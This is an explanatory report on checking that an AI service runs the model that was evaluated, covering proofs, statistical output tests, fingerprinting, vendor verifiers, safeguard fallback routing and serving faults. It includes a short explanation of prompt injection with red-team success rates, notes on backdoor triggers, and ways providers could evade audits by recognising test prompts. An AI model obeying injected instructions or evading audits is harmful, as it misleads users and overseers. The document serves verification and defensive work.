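The same method can connect a published test score to a set of weights. The developer commits to the weights, proves the model's output on every test question, and publishes the score with the proofs. If the service later proves its answers against the same commitment, a customer can tell that the model with that score is the one answering. Neither step requires showing anyone the weights. South and colleagues built an early version in 2024. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, their system could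 convert models in a common file format and worked on several kinds of network, but the largest had about 250,000 weights. The proofs show that the score is correct for those questions, but not whether the questions are a good test of the model.

Proving how a developer trained a model is harder, because training repeats a much longer calculation millions of times. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an earlier estimate that it would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. They propose a design that, by their own estimate, would add only 2% to 10%:

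1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the data, the starting weights and a description of the model.
2. During training, it keeps publishing hashes of selected intermediate results. A device on the network separately hashes the data that passes between machines.
3. An auditor picks a step at random, and the developer repeats it on its own GPUs.
4. The developer then proves that the repeated values match the published hashes and that randomly chosen operations among them are correct.

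The developer saves so much because it proves only samples of the run, like the random segments in ordinary retraining checks. The network device makes it harder to invent records for training that never happened. The proof would also cover the GPU's actual rounding rather than a fixed-point version, so the developer has to make its training exactly repeatable, which accounts for most of the overhead. In a test on a Llama model with seven billion weights, repeatable training took 1.6% to 8.2% longer.

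The 2% to 10% figure does not include producing the proofs, and nobody has built the full system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working prototype would take about three years and list 13 problems to solve first. The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V4, or the reinforcement learning that usually follows initial training.

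## Testing a service from outside without its weights

Most customers of an AI service get no attestation, log of batch sizes or proof, so they can only send prompts and compare the answers with a reference. If the model's weights are public, the customer can run a trusted copy as the reference. If the weights are secret, the reference has to be other answers, either earlier ones from the same service or, for a reseller, ones from the developer's own service. Comparing with earlier answers can show that a service has changed, but not that it had the right model to begin with.

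Answers also vary by chance unless the provider accepts a shared seed, so the customer usually has to collect many answers from the service and judge whether they and the evaluated model's answers could plausibly have come from the same model.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a test that later studies often use as a baseline:

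1. Choose about 25 prompts, such as the openings of Wikipedia passages that the model has to continue.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from the service and ten from the trusted copy, with the same settings.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token.
4. Average these counts for pairs from the copy (A), pairs from the service (B) and mixed pairs (C), then compute A + B − 2C.
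5. Shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recompute the result. If the real result is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the models differ.

Suppose the averages are 12, 14 and 11. The result is 12 + 14 − (2 × 11) = 4. If the service were running the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero.

In trials with ten answers per prompt, 250 in all, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantized and watermarked models. A watermark is a hidden pattern in word choice that lets a company recognise its model's text. The test nearly always detected a swap to a different model, but it detected swaps between some pairs of Llama models only about three-quarters of the time.

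In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 Llama services from nine companies, for less than a dollar per audit, and 11 failed. Perplexity's services failed every test. Their answers seemed less varied than the original model's, but a sampling setting could cause that without any change to the weights. Together AI's services passed every test, although the company had disclosed that it used quantization, so either the tested services weren't quantized or the test missed it. The paper discloses that Liang, a coauthor, is a cofounder of Together AI.

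### Ranking one answer among a hundred

Sending the same prompt ten times looks unusual, and a provider that noticed could use the right model for those requests. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt to the service only once and use questions from real conversations. The trusted copy does the repetitive work:

1. Get one answer from the service and 100 answers to the same prompt from the copy.
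2. Score every answer by how unlikely its tokens are according to the copy. The copy ranks all possible tokens at each position, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer.
3. Find the share of the copy's answers that score lower than the service's answer. If 37 do, the service's answer has position 0.37. Break ties at random.
4. Do the same for 99 more prompts, and check whether the 100 positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

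If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the copy's answers. If it runs a model that often picks tokens the copy considers unlikely, too many of its answers will have positions near 1. Scoring the answers requires the model's weights, so this test can't check a model whose weights are secret.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests using 100 requests to the service for each. They simulated providers that sent anywhere from none to all of their traffic to a substitute model, and averaged the detection rate over that range. A perfect test would score close to 1 and a useless one about 0.05, because both tests are allowed to wrongly accuse 5% of honest providers.

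| Substitute | Rank test | Gao and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mistral or Gemma with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

Both tests easily detected a hidden system prompt that weakened the model's safeguards, but 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma were practically invisible.

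Tests that compare text can also raise false alarms over formatting. Gao and colleagues' test flagged Hugging Face's Mistral service every time, because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged the service 21% of the time.

### Questions that identify a model

The simplest way to identify a model is to ask it what it is. Cai and colleagues found that models usually named their family and developer, but reliably answered fewer than 5% of questions about details such as size or quantization. A system prompt telling a model that it was Llama generally made it identify itself as Llama.

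*LLMmap* (2024) describes a more careful method, in which the tester sends a few questions that different models tend to answer differently, and a trained classifier matches the answers to a known model version. This doesn't require the weights, but the classifier needs example answers from every model it is meant to recognise.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied both LLMmap and Gao and colleagues' test to shadow APIs, which resell access to well-known models. Both methods indicated that one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from OpenAI's. The two results together are better evidence than either alone, because the methods use different prompts and compare the answers differently. But fingerprints are generally designed to survive small changes to a model, so a quantized or lightly fine-tuned copy may well pass as the original.

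### Which substitutions the tests miss

Cai and colleagues tested several methods against providers that try to avoid detection. Swapping in an unrelated model is the easiest cheat to detect. Earlier classifiers could tell different models' writing apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in one series about 80%. When Cai and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier to tell four models from their 8-bit versions, it was right 48% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing.

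Benchmark scores did not help much either, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. Comparing texts word for word would have flagged every service, because even with greedy decoding, the answers of commercial services never exactly matched those of a local copy across 100 questions.

Gao and colleagues' test caught 8-bit versions of the smaller models less than 20% of the time, usually close to its false-alarm rate, the rate at which it would wrongly flag an honest provider. It did better on a larger model, but detection fell to roughly the false-alarm rate when the provider mixed in genuine answers and only 20% came from the substitute. These results are hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' own, which were good for 8-bit versions too, because the two studies used similar prompts, answer lengths and temperatures. Zhu and colleagues'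 figures support the more pessimistic results. A few hundred answers probably aren't enough for a customer to reliably detect an 8-bit copy.

Cai and colleagues consider log probabilities the strongest evidence available without special hardware. These are the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens, and they can shift even when the chosen token stays the same. But the provider decides whether to reveal them. In March 2025, OpenAI returned them for up to 20 tokens at each position, and Anthropic didn't return any.

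### Using earlier answers as the reference

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to monitor services for changes. The method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. It averages these over about ten requests and compares the averages with earlier ones. It detected small deliberate changes to five models with an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for their test.

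The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months. They found 36 likely changes, or roughly one per service per year, among the 147 services run by six of the companies. The method's main limitation is that only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned log probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using only the text it returns. The tester looks for prompts where two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, the service sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the service always returns the same token.

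To find these prompts, they send many short inputs three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. They sample each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference, then three times at every later check. A prompt with two equally likely answers has a 1 in 4 chance of giving the same answer three times even if the model hasn't changed. With five such prompts, the chance that all of them do is 1 in 1,024.

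This method had an AUC of 0.87 at detecting models changed by a single step of fine-tuning. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes at eight of 53 commercial services. One of these changes matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which showed that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion.

An evaluator who has only API access could use either method to collect a baseline during the evaluation, then check the public service against it later. The evaluator should keep the prompts private so that the provider can't give them special treatment. A mismatch would still need an explanation, because new GPUs or a new system prompt can also change the results.

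### Honest changes that look like substitution

Providers often have good reasons to change a model's settings, but Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *CertClaim* that such changes can make test results badly misleading. They studied coding agents, which use a model to read, edit and run code, and whose providers control many of the settings. They ran the genuine Qwen3.5-27B in nine plausible configurations and audited it with six existing methods. Every method wrongly flagged the honest service in at least one configuration. Gao and colleagues' test and the rank test did so every time the service switched off the model's reasoning mode.

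When Lu and colleagues compared honest services against only the default configuration, quadrupling the number of tasks raised the rate of false accusations from 24% to 37%. A larger sample makes any real difference easier to detect, including a harmless one.

CertClaim therefore starts with a list of configurations the provider may use. The auditor runs coding tasks on the genuine model in each one and records how it behaves, such as how it moves between editing and testing, and how it answers separate probe questions. The auditor then gives the service similar tasks and rejects the provider's claim only if no single permitted configuration can explain all the evidence. A quantized model whose coding resembles one configuration and whose probe answers resemble another would still fail.

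Lu and colleagues tested this on eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. False accusations stayed within the 5% limit, allowing for sampling error, in all 18 test settings. Their method's average AUC was 0.992, while no existing method exceeded 0.77. The table shows the AUC for each type of substitute. An AUC of 0.5 or less is no better than guessing.

| Substitute | Gao and colleagues' test | LLMmap | CertClaim |
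|---|---|---|---|
| Another model family | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Another model from the same developer | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| The claimed model with further training | 0.63 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| A quantized copy (4-bit or 6-bit) | 0.49 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| A blend of the claimed model and a close relative | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

CertClaim is much less reliable if the provider can recognise the probe questions. When Lu and colleagues had the genuine model answer half of one type of probe, detection of a 4-bit copy fell to 15%. A simple classifier could recognise at least 99.6% of audits that used invented coding tasks. It could recognise at most 1.1% of audits that used real bug reports drawn from the same projects as other customers' requests. Auditors should therefore use tasks that resemble ordinary traffic.

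For secret models, CertClaim takes its examples of genuine behavior from the developer's own service, so it can show that a reseller's "Claude Opus 5.5" differs from Anthropic's, but not whether Anthropic is serving the checkpoint that someone evaluated. CertClaim also depends on the list of permitted configurations. If the list is too short, the auditor will accuse honest providers, and if it is too broad, some substitutes will pass.

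### A hidden pattern in reasoning summaries

Some services hide a model's full reasoning and show users only a short summary. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check a model's identity from these summaries. An auditor assigns each model a secret list of about 30% of the tokens in its vocabulary, then trains an adapter that makes the model use those tokens more often in its summaries. Later, the auditor counts the listed tokens in a published summary and compares the count with what is normal for the claimed model.

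At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method caught on average between 97.5% and 100% of swaps among four small models, depending on the subject of the questions. It also usually caught 8-bit versions of three of the models, but often missed 8-bit versions of the smallest. Translating the summaries into another language and back reduced average detection to 79%. In the worst case, an imitator trained on published summaries passed 63% of the time.

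The check needs only the summary, but the provider has to install the adapter beforehand, so the test is not purely external. A provider could also generate the summary with the claimed model and the answer with a cheaper one. The method would suit a provider that has agreed to be audited, if the auditor has another way to confirm that the same model produced both the answer and the summary.

### Moonshot's comparison of Kimi K2 vendors

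Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and many companies sell access to them. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports large differences in how well these vendors' versions of Kimi K2 made tool calls. A tool call is a request from the model to other software, for instance to search the web, and must follow a fixed format. Moonshot worried that customers were choosing vendors for speed and price without noticing the loss of accuracy.

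It therefore published a test that anyone could run. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends Moonshot's prompts to a vendor and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. It checks whether the model made a tool call or stopped for another reason, and what the call contained. SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier by MoonshotAI* gives these results for an early version with about 4,000 requests:

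| Service | Similarity to Moonshot's own service |
|---|---|
| Moonshot's Turbo version | 99.26% |
| NovitaAI | 92.87% |
| Groq | 89.39% |
| Fireworks | 88.83% |
| Nebius | 70.49% |
| Chutes | 49.12% |
| AtlasCloud | 48.93% |

The lowest scores are too far from Moonshot's own to be ordinary variation, but they don't show that those vendors used different weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to reproduce Moonshot's results with the vLLM software. Its main advice is to use copies of the model with updated chat templates. A vendor could therefore have served the right weights with an old template and still scored badly.

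Moonshot has since expanded the programme. In November 2025, it tested vendors' versions of K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, and reported separately on whether they made tool calls at the right times and whether the calls were in the right format. It released a broader Kimi Vendor Verifier with Kimi K2.6 in 2026. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* gives official scores for vendors to match, including 98.4 on a mathematics test and 91.0 on reading text in images. The *Kimi K2.6* model card recommends the tool for checking that a deployment is correct. According to the card, the official weights are already in 4-bit form, so a vendor that serves K2.6 in 4 bits may not have downgraded the model.

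The programme is most useful for finding mistakes, since a vendor can run the test and fix its software. It would be easier to cheat than a private test, because the prompts and Moonshot's reference results are public. Moonshot also competes with the vendors it ranks, and Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) promotes its own service alongside the results. But anyone can repeat the comparison, so customers don't have to trust Moonshot's scores.

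### What a passed or failed test justifies

A passed test shows only that the chosen prompts didn't reveal a difference. Two different models may give matching answers to every prompt tried, especially if one is a lightly altered copy of the other. If a backdoor were triggered only by a particular string of ten random letters, a tester would have about 141 trillion strings to try. *Real Money, Fake Models* also warns against treating a pass as certification.

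A failed test is stronger evidence, but it is evidence only that the answers differ from the reference. The customer should first check the reference by running the same test on two copies known to be genuine, preferably on different GPUs. They should also confirm that the chat template, temperature and answer length match the service's, and check some answers for trivial differences like Hugging Face's missing space.

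If the difference remains, the customer should repeat the test with new prompts on another day. Someone who tests 31 honest services at the usual 5% threshold should expect one or two false alarms. Gao and colleagues reduced this risk by using a 1% threshold and failing a service only if it failed at least half of ten repeated tests.

If a service repeatedly fails the test, the customer has good reason to ask the provider which checkpoint, precision and settings it uses, and whether anything changed recently. The customer can then test the service again against a reference set up the same way. If the provider's answer doesn't explain the difference, the customer can reasonably ask for attestation or the records needed to re-run a request. In the meantime, they shouldn't assume the published evaluation applies to the service. If they depend on a particular safety result, they can run that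 evaluation on the service.

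## Parts of a running AI system that a weight hash does not cover

Knowing which checkpoint a provider uses may not tell a customer which system is answering. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the safeguards the only difference. Both would have the same weight hash, so a match would not tell a user which one they had reached.

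### Scores that depend on the safeguards

When Fable's safeguards flag a request, another model often answers it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Claude Opus 5. API customers have to set up this fallback themselves. A user who sends every request to "Fable 5.2" may therefore get answers from three models.

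The published scores for 5.2 come from both configurations. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% with its safeguards on and Mythos scored 75.3%, a difference too small to mean much. For protein design and two cybersecurity tests, Anthropic gives only Mythos's scores, so the 85.1% reported for protein design belongs to a system that Fable customers may not be allowed to use.

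The safeguards made more difference in the previous release. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, each with a standard error of about two points (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). In a footnote quoted in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". As paddo points out, the tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs but not cybersecurity, so Fable probably lost most of those five points to false alarms.

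Safeguards can also make a security result look worse. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email, and hopes that the model obeys them. The security company Gray Swan supplied the attacks for three tests of Fable 5.1 with fallback switched on:

| Test | Requests another model answered | Attacks that succeeded overall | Attacks that succeeded against Fable itself |
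|---|---|---|---|
| Automated attacker, coding tasks | 95% | 9.26% | 0 of 369 |
| Stronger automated attacker, coding tasks | About 64% | 56.87% | 0 of 2,826 |
| Fixed set of known attacks | 23% | About 0.07% | 4 of 5,471 |

The overall rate is fa + (1 − f)b, where f is the share of requests that fall back, a is the success rate against the fallback model, and b is the success rate against Fable. In the first test, f was 0.95, a was 9.77% and b was zero, so the overall rate was 0.95 × 9.77%, or about 9.3%. That result mostly measures Opus 4.8, the fallback model. If Anthropic chose a more robust fallback model, "Fable" would score better even though its weights had not changed.

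Fable 5.1 may still be vulnerable to these attacks. The classifier (a program that sorts requests) decided which requests Fable answered, and it may have kept the most dangerous attacks from reaching the model. Even if those 369 requests had been a random sample, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.8%.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, so the average user may rarely encounter the fallback. But a security engineer's sessions could be much more like Gray Swan's tests than like an average session.

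DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that when a request was flagged, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. An evaluator who didn't search the logs could attribute Opus's answers to Fable. Through the API, a flagged request produced a refusal, and the evaluator could count it as a failure or retry the request on Opus. Some independent evaluators tried to measure Fable alone, and others measured the service as customers would experience it. Both approaches are reasonable, but their scores describe different systems.

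Users can also mistake a safeguard for a change in the weights. paddo writes that many people thought Fable 5 had become less capable when it returned in July after a suspension. BridgeBench, an outside tester, reran its benchmark and traced the apparent decline to a classifier that passed the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Outside testing can't prove that the weights were identical, but this result was a good reason to check the routing before accusing Anthropic of swapping them.

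### What evidence each component allows

Much of what surrounds the weights is stored in files, which a provider can hash and include in an attested software image, as described earlier for Tinfoil. Other parts change with each request, so a hash taken in advance can't cover them.

| Component | Can the provider hash it? | Can hardware attest it? | What to log for each request | What an outsider can test |
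|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | Yes, if it is in the measured files | The full text after the server fills in dates and names | Whether the model follows the instructions |
| Input and output filters | Yes, including their own weights | Yes | Whether a filter acted, and how | Which sample requests they block |
| Routing between models | The rules, yes | The rules, yes | The model that wrote each part of the answer | Only large differences between models |
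| Sampling settings | The defaults, yes | The defaults, yes | The temperature, seed and other values used | Usually only over many answers |
| Tools | Their code and descriptions, yes | Only the ones inside the attested machine | Every call and reply | Whether known tasks still work |
| Memory | Only a snapshot | The code that retrieves it, but not whether the contents are suitable | The text added to the request | Whether saved facts affect answers |
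| Reasoning budget | The default, yes | The default, yes | The setting applied and the tokens used | Roughly, from speed, cost and quality |

A filter needs almost as detailed a record as the main model. It may have its own checkpoint, and it has a threshold for flagging requests and a rule for handling flagged ones. Anthropic's verification programs relax some safeguards for approved customers, so the record also needs to include the customer's level of access. Otherwise, an evaluator with special access could test a more permissive system than the public gets under the same model name.

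Attesting the routing rules doesn't show which model handled a particular request, because the rules may depend on the request's content or on how busy the servers are. The verifier needs the name of the model that produced each answer, linked to that model's hash. The model can change partway through a long conversation. In a browser test of Fable 5.1, sessions fell back to another model in about 16% of attempts, and those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks.

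The reasoning budget limits how much a model works through a problem before it answers. A larger budget usually helps, but on FrontierCode, a test of changes to real software projects, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort because it made more unrequested edits at higher settings. The setting can also affect safety. Gray Swan's stronger attacker succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in 19.47% of attempts with reasoning on and 40.30% with it off.

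The log should record the setting the server applied, which may differ from the one the tester intended. Gray Swan found that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" for earlier reports had used reasoning. Anthropic had changed the API's default to make newer models reason unless a request explicitly turned reasoning off, so unchanged test code could run under a different setting.

Tools and memory are harder to verify because their contents come from elsewhere. Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, without tools and 65.0% with them. A verifier can hash a search tool's code, but the same search may return different results tomorrow. To reproduce an answer exactly, the verifier needs the results the model saw. Memory adds notes from a user's earlier conversations, which may be too private for the provider to share. The provider can log a cryptographic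 commitment to the notes and reveal the text only if the user agrees.

A problem in a test may come from the tools. Mowshowitz quotes the 5.2 system card on a biology trial in which teams had significant operational difficulties. Anthropic attributed these to "specific product surfaces and tool use", not necessarily to the model's abilities. Repeating the trial with the same weights in a different app might give a different result.

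### Version names, change logs and published prompts

Pinning a version means requesting one named release of a model instead of the newest one. This keeps the customer from being moved automatically to the next release, but the provider can still change the parts of the system around the weights.

Anthropic changed a safeguard on Fable 5 two days after releasing the model, without changing the model's name. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 is dated June 9, and its change log has a June 11 entry about a safeguard on the development of frontier AI models. The new version triggers a fallback to an Opus model. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the original wording, under which users would not have seen the safeguard act, and says that Anthropic reversed this within 48 hours.

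The change log lets readers connect a result with a version of the safeguards. Anthropic also removed a footnote about how models behaved under the old safeguard, and noted that the welfare concerns in the card applied to the old version. But a log in a PDF depends on the company to record every change, and it doesn't identify the exact classifier or prompt that was running on a given day.

A published system prompt can likewise be accurate but leave out part of what the model receives. Anthropic publishes prompts for its Claude apps, but Willison, in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025), complained that they omitted the descriptions of the model's tools, which he had to read in a leaked copy.

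A system prompt can change between evaluation and release. Anthropic ran some of its safety tests with a "near-final" version of Fable 5.1's system prompt for the Claude app. The final edits may have been trivial, but readers have no hash or list of changes to check.

xAI began publishing the prompts for its Grok chatbot in May 2025, after someone made an unauthorized change that made Grok bring up a political topic in unrelated conversations. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. The company blamed an update, active for 16 hours, to code outside the language model. Publishing prompts makes them easier to criticize, but users need an attested hash to know that a server is using the published text. They also need to know what other code adds to it.

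### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

Correct weights can also give bad answers because of ordinary engineering mistakes. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults degraded the answers of several Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them:

| Fault | Started | Repaired | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | August 5 | Fix deployed from September 4 | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs |
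| Corrupted output | August 25 | September 2 | Models sometimes produced Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code |
| Faulty token selection | August 25 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 | The server sometimes dropped the most likely next token |

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to the wrong kind of server was likely to be sent there again, and some users had much worse service than the average user.

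The second fault came from a misconfiguration on servers using Google's TPU chips. A change meant to improve speed occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely.

The third involved the step where a server shortlists the most likely tokens before choosing one. The servers used an approximate method to save time, and a bug in the compiler for Google's chips sometimes made that method return the wrong shortlist. A workaround for a separate rounding problem had hidden the bug until engineers replaced it with what they thought was a proper solution. The bug was hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on unrelated operations, and even on whether debugging tools were on.

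Users began complaining in early August, before Anthropic's tests had detected the faults. The complaints looked like normal variation at first, and the company investigated only when they persisted late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could examine, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic said it had not reduced quality in response to demand or server load, and promised more sensitive evaluations, including continuous ones on the servers that customers use.

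A hash of the weights would not have revealed the second or third fault, because both occurred after the model had loaded. Attestation might have correctly identified the software without revealing that it was faulty. Re-execution had a better chance of catching the faults, since a dropped or corrupted token would usually score very badly against a healthy copy. But a verifier who copied the provider's whole serving stack, bugs included, might have reproduced the error and recorded a match. Some checks are therefore worth running on independently written software, even though this makes small rounding differences more common.

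If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, a tester needs to send 373 requests for a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. With sticky routing, even a sample that large can miss the fault, because hundreds of requests from one account may all go to healthy servers. A tester should therefore spread the requests over several accounts, regions and days.

### When to repeat an evaluation

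Providers change their systems too often for anyone to repeat a full evaluation every time. A verifier can decide how much to repeat by asking which of the earlier results the change could have affected:

| What the update could affect | What to do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No answers, as shown by an exact replay | Keep the evaluation | Splitting the weights into different files |
| Some results, which the verifier can identify | Repeat those tests and a random sample of the others | A new filter threshold, a new fallback model |
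| Any result, by an unknown amount | Run a new evaluation | Further training, a tool that gives the model new powers |

The provider should have to show that an update belongs in one of the first two rows. The evaluator's logs make this easier. For example, if the logs record which Terminal-Bench tasks triggered Fable's cyber safeguards, a verifier can start with those tasks when Anthropic changes the classifier, then sample the rest for new false alarms. The scores for Mythos without that classifier would remain valid.

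Replaying recorded requests can show whether a faster kernel changes the model's internal values, which is why the rule requires a replay and not just a description of the update. If the values match bit for bit, the evaluation still holds for the conditions replayed. If they differ slightly, the verifier can compare the differences with those between healthy GPUs and repeat a sample of the tests. If the differences are larger than those between healthy GPUs, the provider should fix the kernel or pay for a new evaluation. The replay should use the real servers under normal load, because Anthropic's token-selection bug could disappear under other conditions.

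A quantized version needs a new evaluation under this rule because its weights have changed. Any of its answers could be different, even if quantization leaves its average benchmark scores almost unchanged, and a safety evaluation may depend on a few rare failures. The provider might reasonably rerun only a sample of the general knowledge tests, but it should repeat the safety tests in full.

Under the rule, a new system prompt doesn't affect tests of the model without a system prompt, but it puts all the results from the app in doubt, because the prompt comes before every conversation there. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its app's prompt improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. If a new prompt dropped those instructions, the verifier should repeat the harmful-request tests first. A corrected spelling mistake probably requires repeating only a small sample of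 the tests, but the verifier should read both versions of the prompt rather than accept the provider's word that the edit was minor.

If a provider compares each release only with the previous one, ten small, acceptable changes could add up to a system quite unlike the one the evaluator tested. The provider should therefore compare each release with the evaluated system. The evaluation also needs an expiry date, because search results, users' saved memories and attackers' methods change even if the provider does nothing.

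### A sample system record

The record below extends the checkpoint record to a whole service. The service and its values are invented, and the hashes are shortened. The provider would sign one record for each configuration it offers, so Fable and Mythos would have separate records with the same first row. The evaluator would fill in the evidence column to show which entries someone checked and which are only the provider's statements.

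| Component | Version on December 1, 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Tensor hash 7c1e…04b9, 16-bit | Evaluator computed the hash; server attests a root hash of the same files |
| Tokenizer, configuration and chat template | Manifest 51aa…e72d | Same as for the weights |
| Adapters and bundled code | None | Evaluator inspected the files |
| Serving software and kernels | Release 8.3, image d90f…3c16 | Attested; outsiders can rebuild it |
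| Hardware | Eight H200 GPUs per copy of the model | Attested |
| System prompt | Version 42, hash 2be8…917a | In the attested image; full text published |
| Input filter | Classifier 6, hash a4f3…60d2, threshold 0.80 | Attested; decisions logged |
| Output filter | Classifier 3, hash 18cd…bb05, threshold 0.90 | Attested; decisions logged |
| Routing and fallback | Flagged requests go to Model B, hash e613…29fc | Rules attested; each answer names its model |
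| Access level | General public | Evaluator used an ordinary account |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, seed chosen by the user | Logged; evaluator re-ran 500 answers |
| Reasoning budget | High, at most 32,000 tokens | Applied setting and token count logged |
| Tools | Search 2.1 and calculator 1.4 | Calculator attested; search replies only logged |
| Memory | Off during the evaluation, on by default for users | Provider's statement; effect not tested |
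| Evaluation | Test suite 5, November 20–28, 2026 | Evaluator signed the results and request logs |
| Changes since the evaluation | System prompt 41 replaced by 42 on November 30 | Signed change log; app tests not yet repeated |
| Expiry | March 1, 2027, or the next change to the weights | Evaluator's decision |

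## What customers, auditors, regulators and rival states can each check

A signed record of a service is useful only to someone who can check its entries, and which entries a verifier can check depends on their relationship with the provider. For example, a customer can download public weights but can't enter the provider's data centre, while a rival state's inspectors might get into the data centre but wouldn't be shown the weights.

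| Verifier | What it may see | Whom it must trust | Which checks to combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a service with public weights | The weights, and its own requests and answers | The chip makers, if it relies on attestation | Hash the download, check any attestation, re-run a sample of its own requests |
| Evaluator of secret weights | Answers through an API, or the weights under supervision | The lab, unless the evaluator computes the hash | Commitment before the test, hash during it, re-runs after release |
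| Regulator | Whatever the law provides, which is now mostly documents | The developer and its auditor | Filed commitments, an auditor's comparison of hashes, re-runs on the premises |
| Rival state | Hashes of network traffic, and agreed findings | Its own computers, and simple parts that both sides can inspect | Network taps, random re-runs in an isolated facility, physical inspection |

### A customer with public weights

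A customer of an open-weight model can download the version an evaluator tested, without anyone's permission, and confirm that its hash matches the evaluator's. If the provider offers attestation, the customer's software can check which weights the server loaded. If not, the customer can ask the provider to accept a random seed with each request, save a random sample of its ordinary traffic, and check the answers against its own copy of the model.

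Checking takes little compute. A model does roughly two operations per weight for each token, so checking 300 answers of 1,000 tokens from a model with eight billion weights takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations. A GPU that performs 400 trillion operations per second would need about 12 seconds.

The customer knows every request it sent, so the provider can't hide any of them. But the customer can check only its own traffic. A provider could recognise the few customers who run tests, give them the evaluated model and give everyone else a cheaper one.

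If the provider offers neither seeds nor attestation, the customer can only compare output texts, which will probably reveal a different model but may miss an 8-bit copy of the evaluated one. A customer who needs more certainty can change providers or run the weights itself.

The new laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois won't help the customer much. They apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so they don't cover a company that only hosts other people's models. New York's law also rules out private lawsuits over violations. The customer should therefore put the promise that the running model is the evaluated one in its contract, along with the checkpoint's hash, the numerical precision, the permitted settings and a right to re-run requests.

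### An evaluator of secret weights

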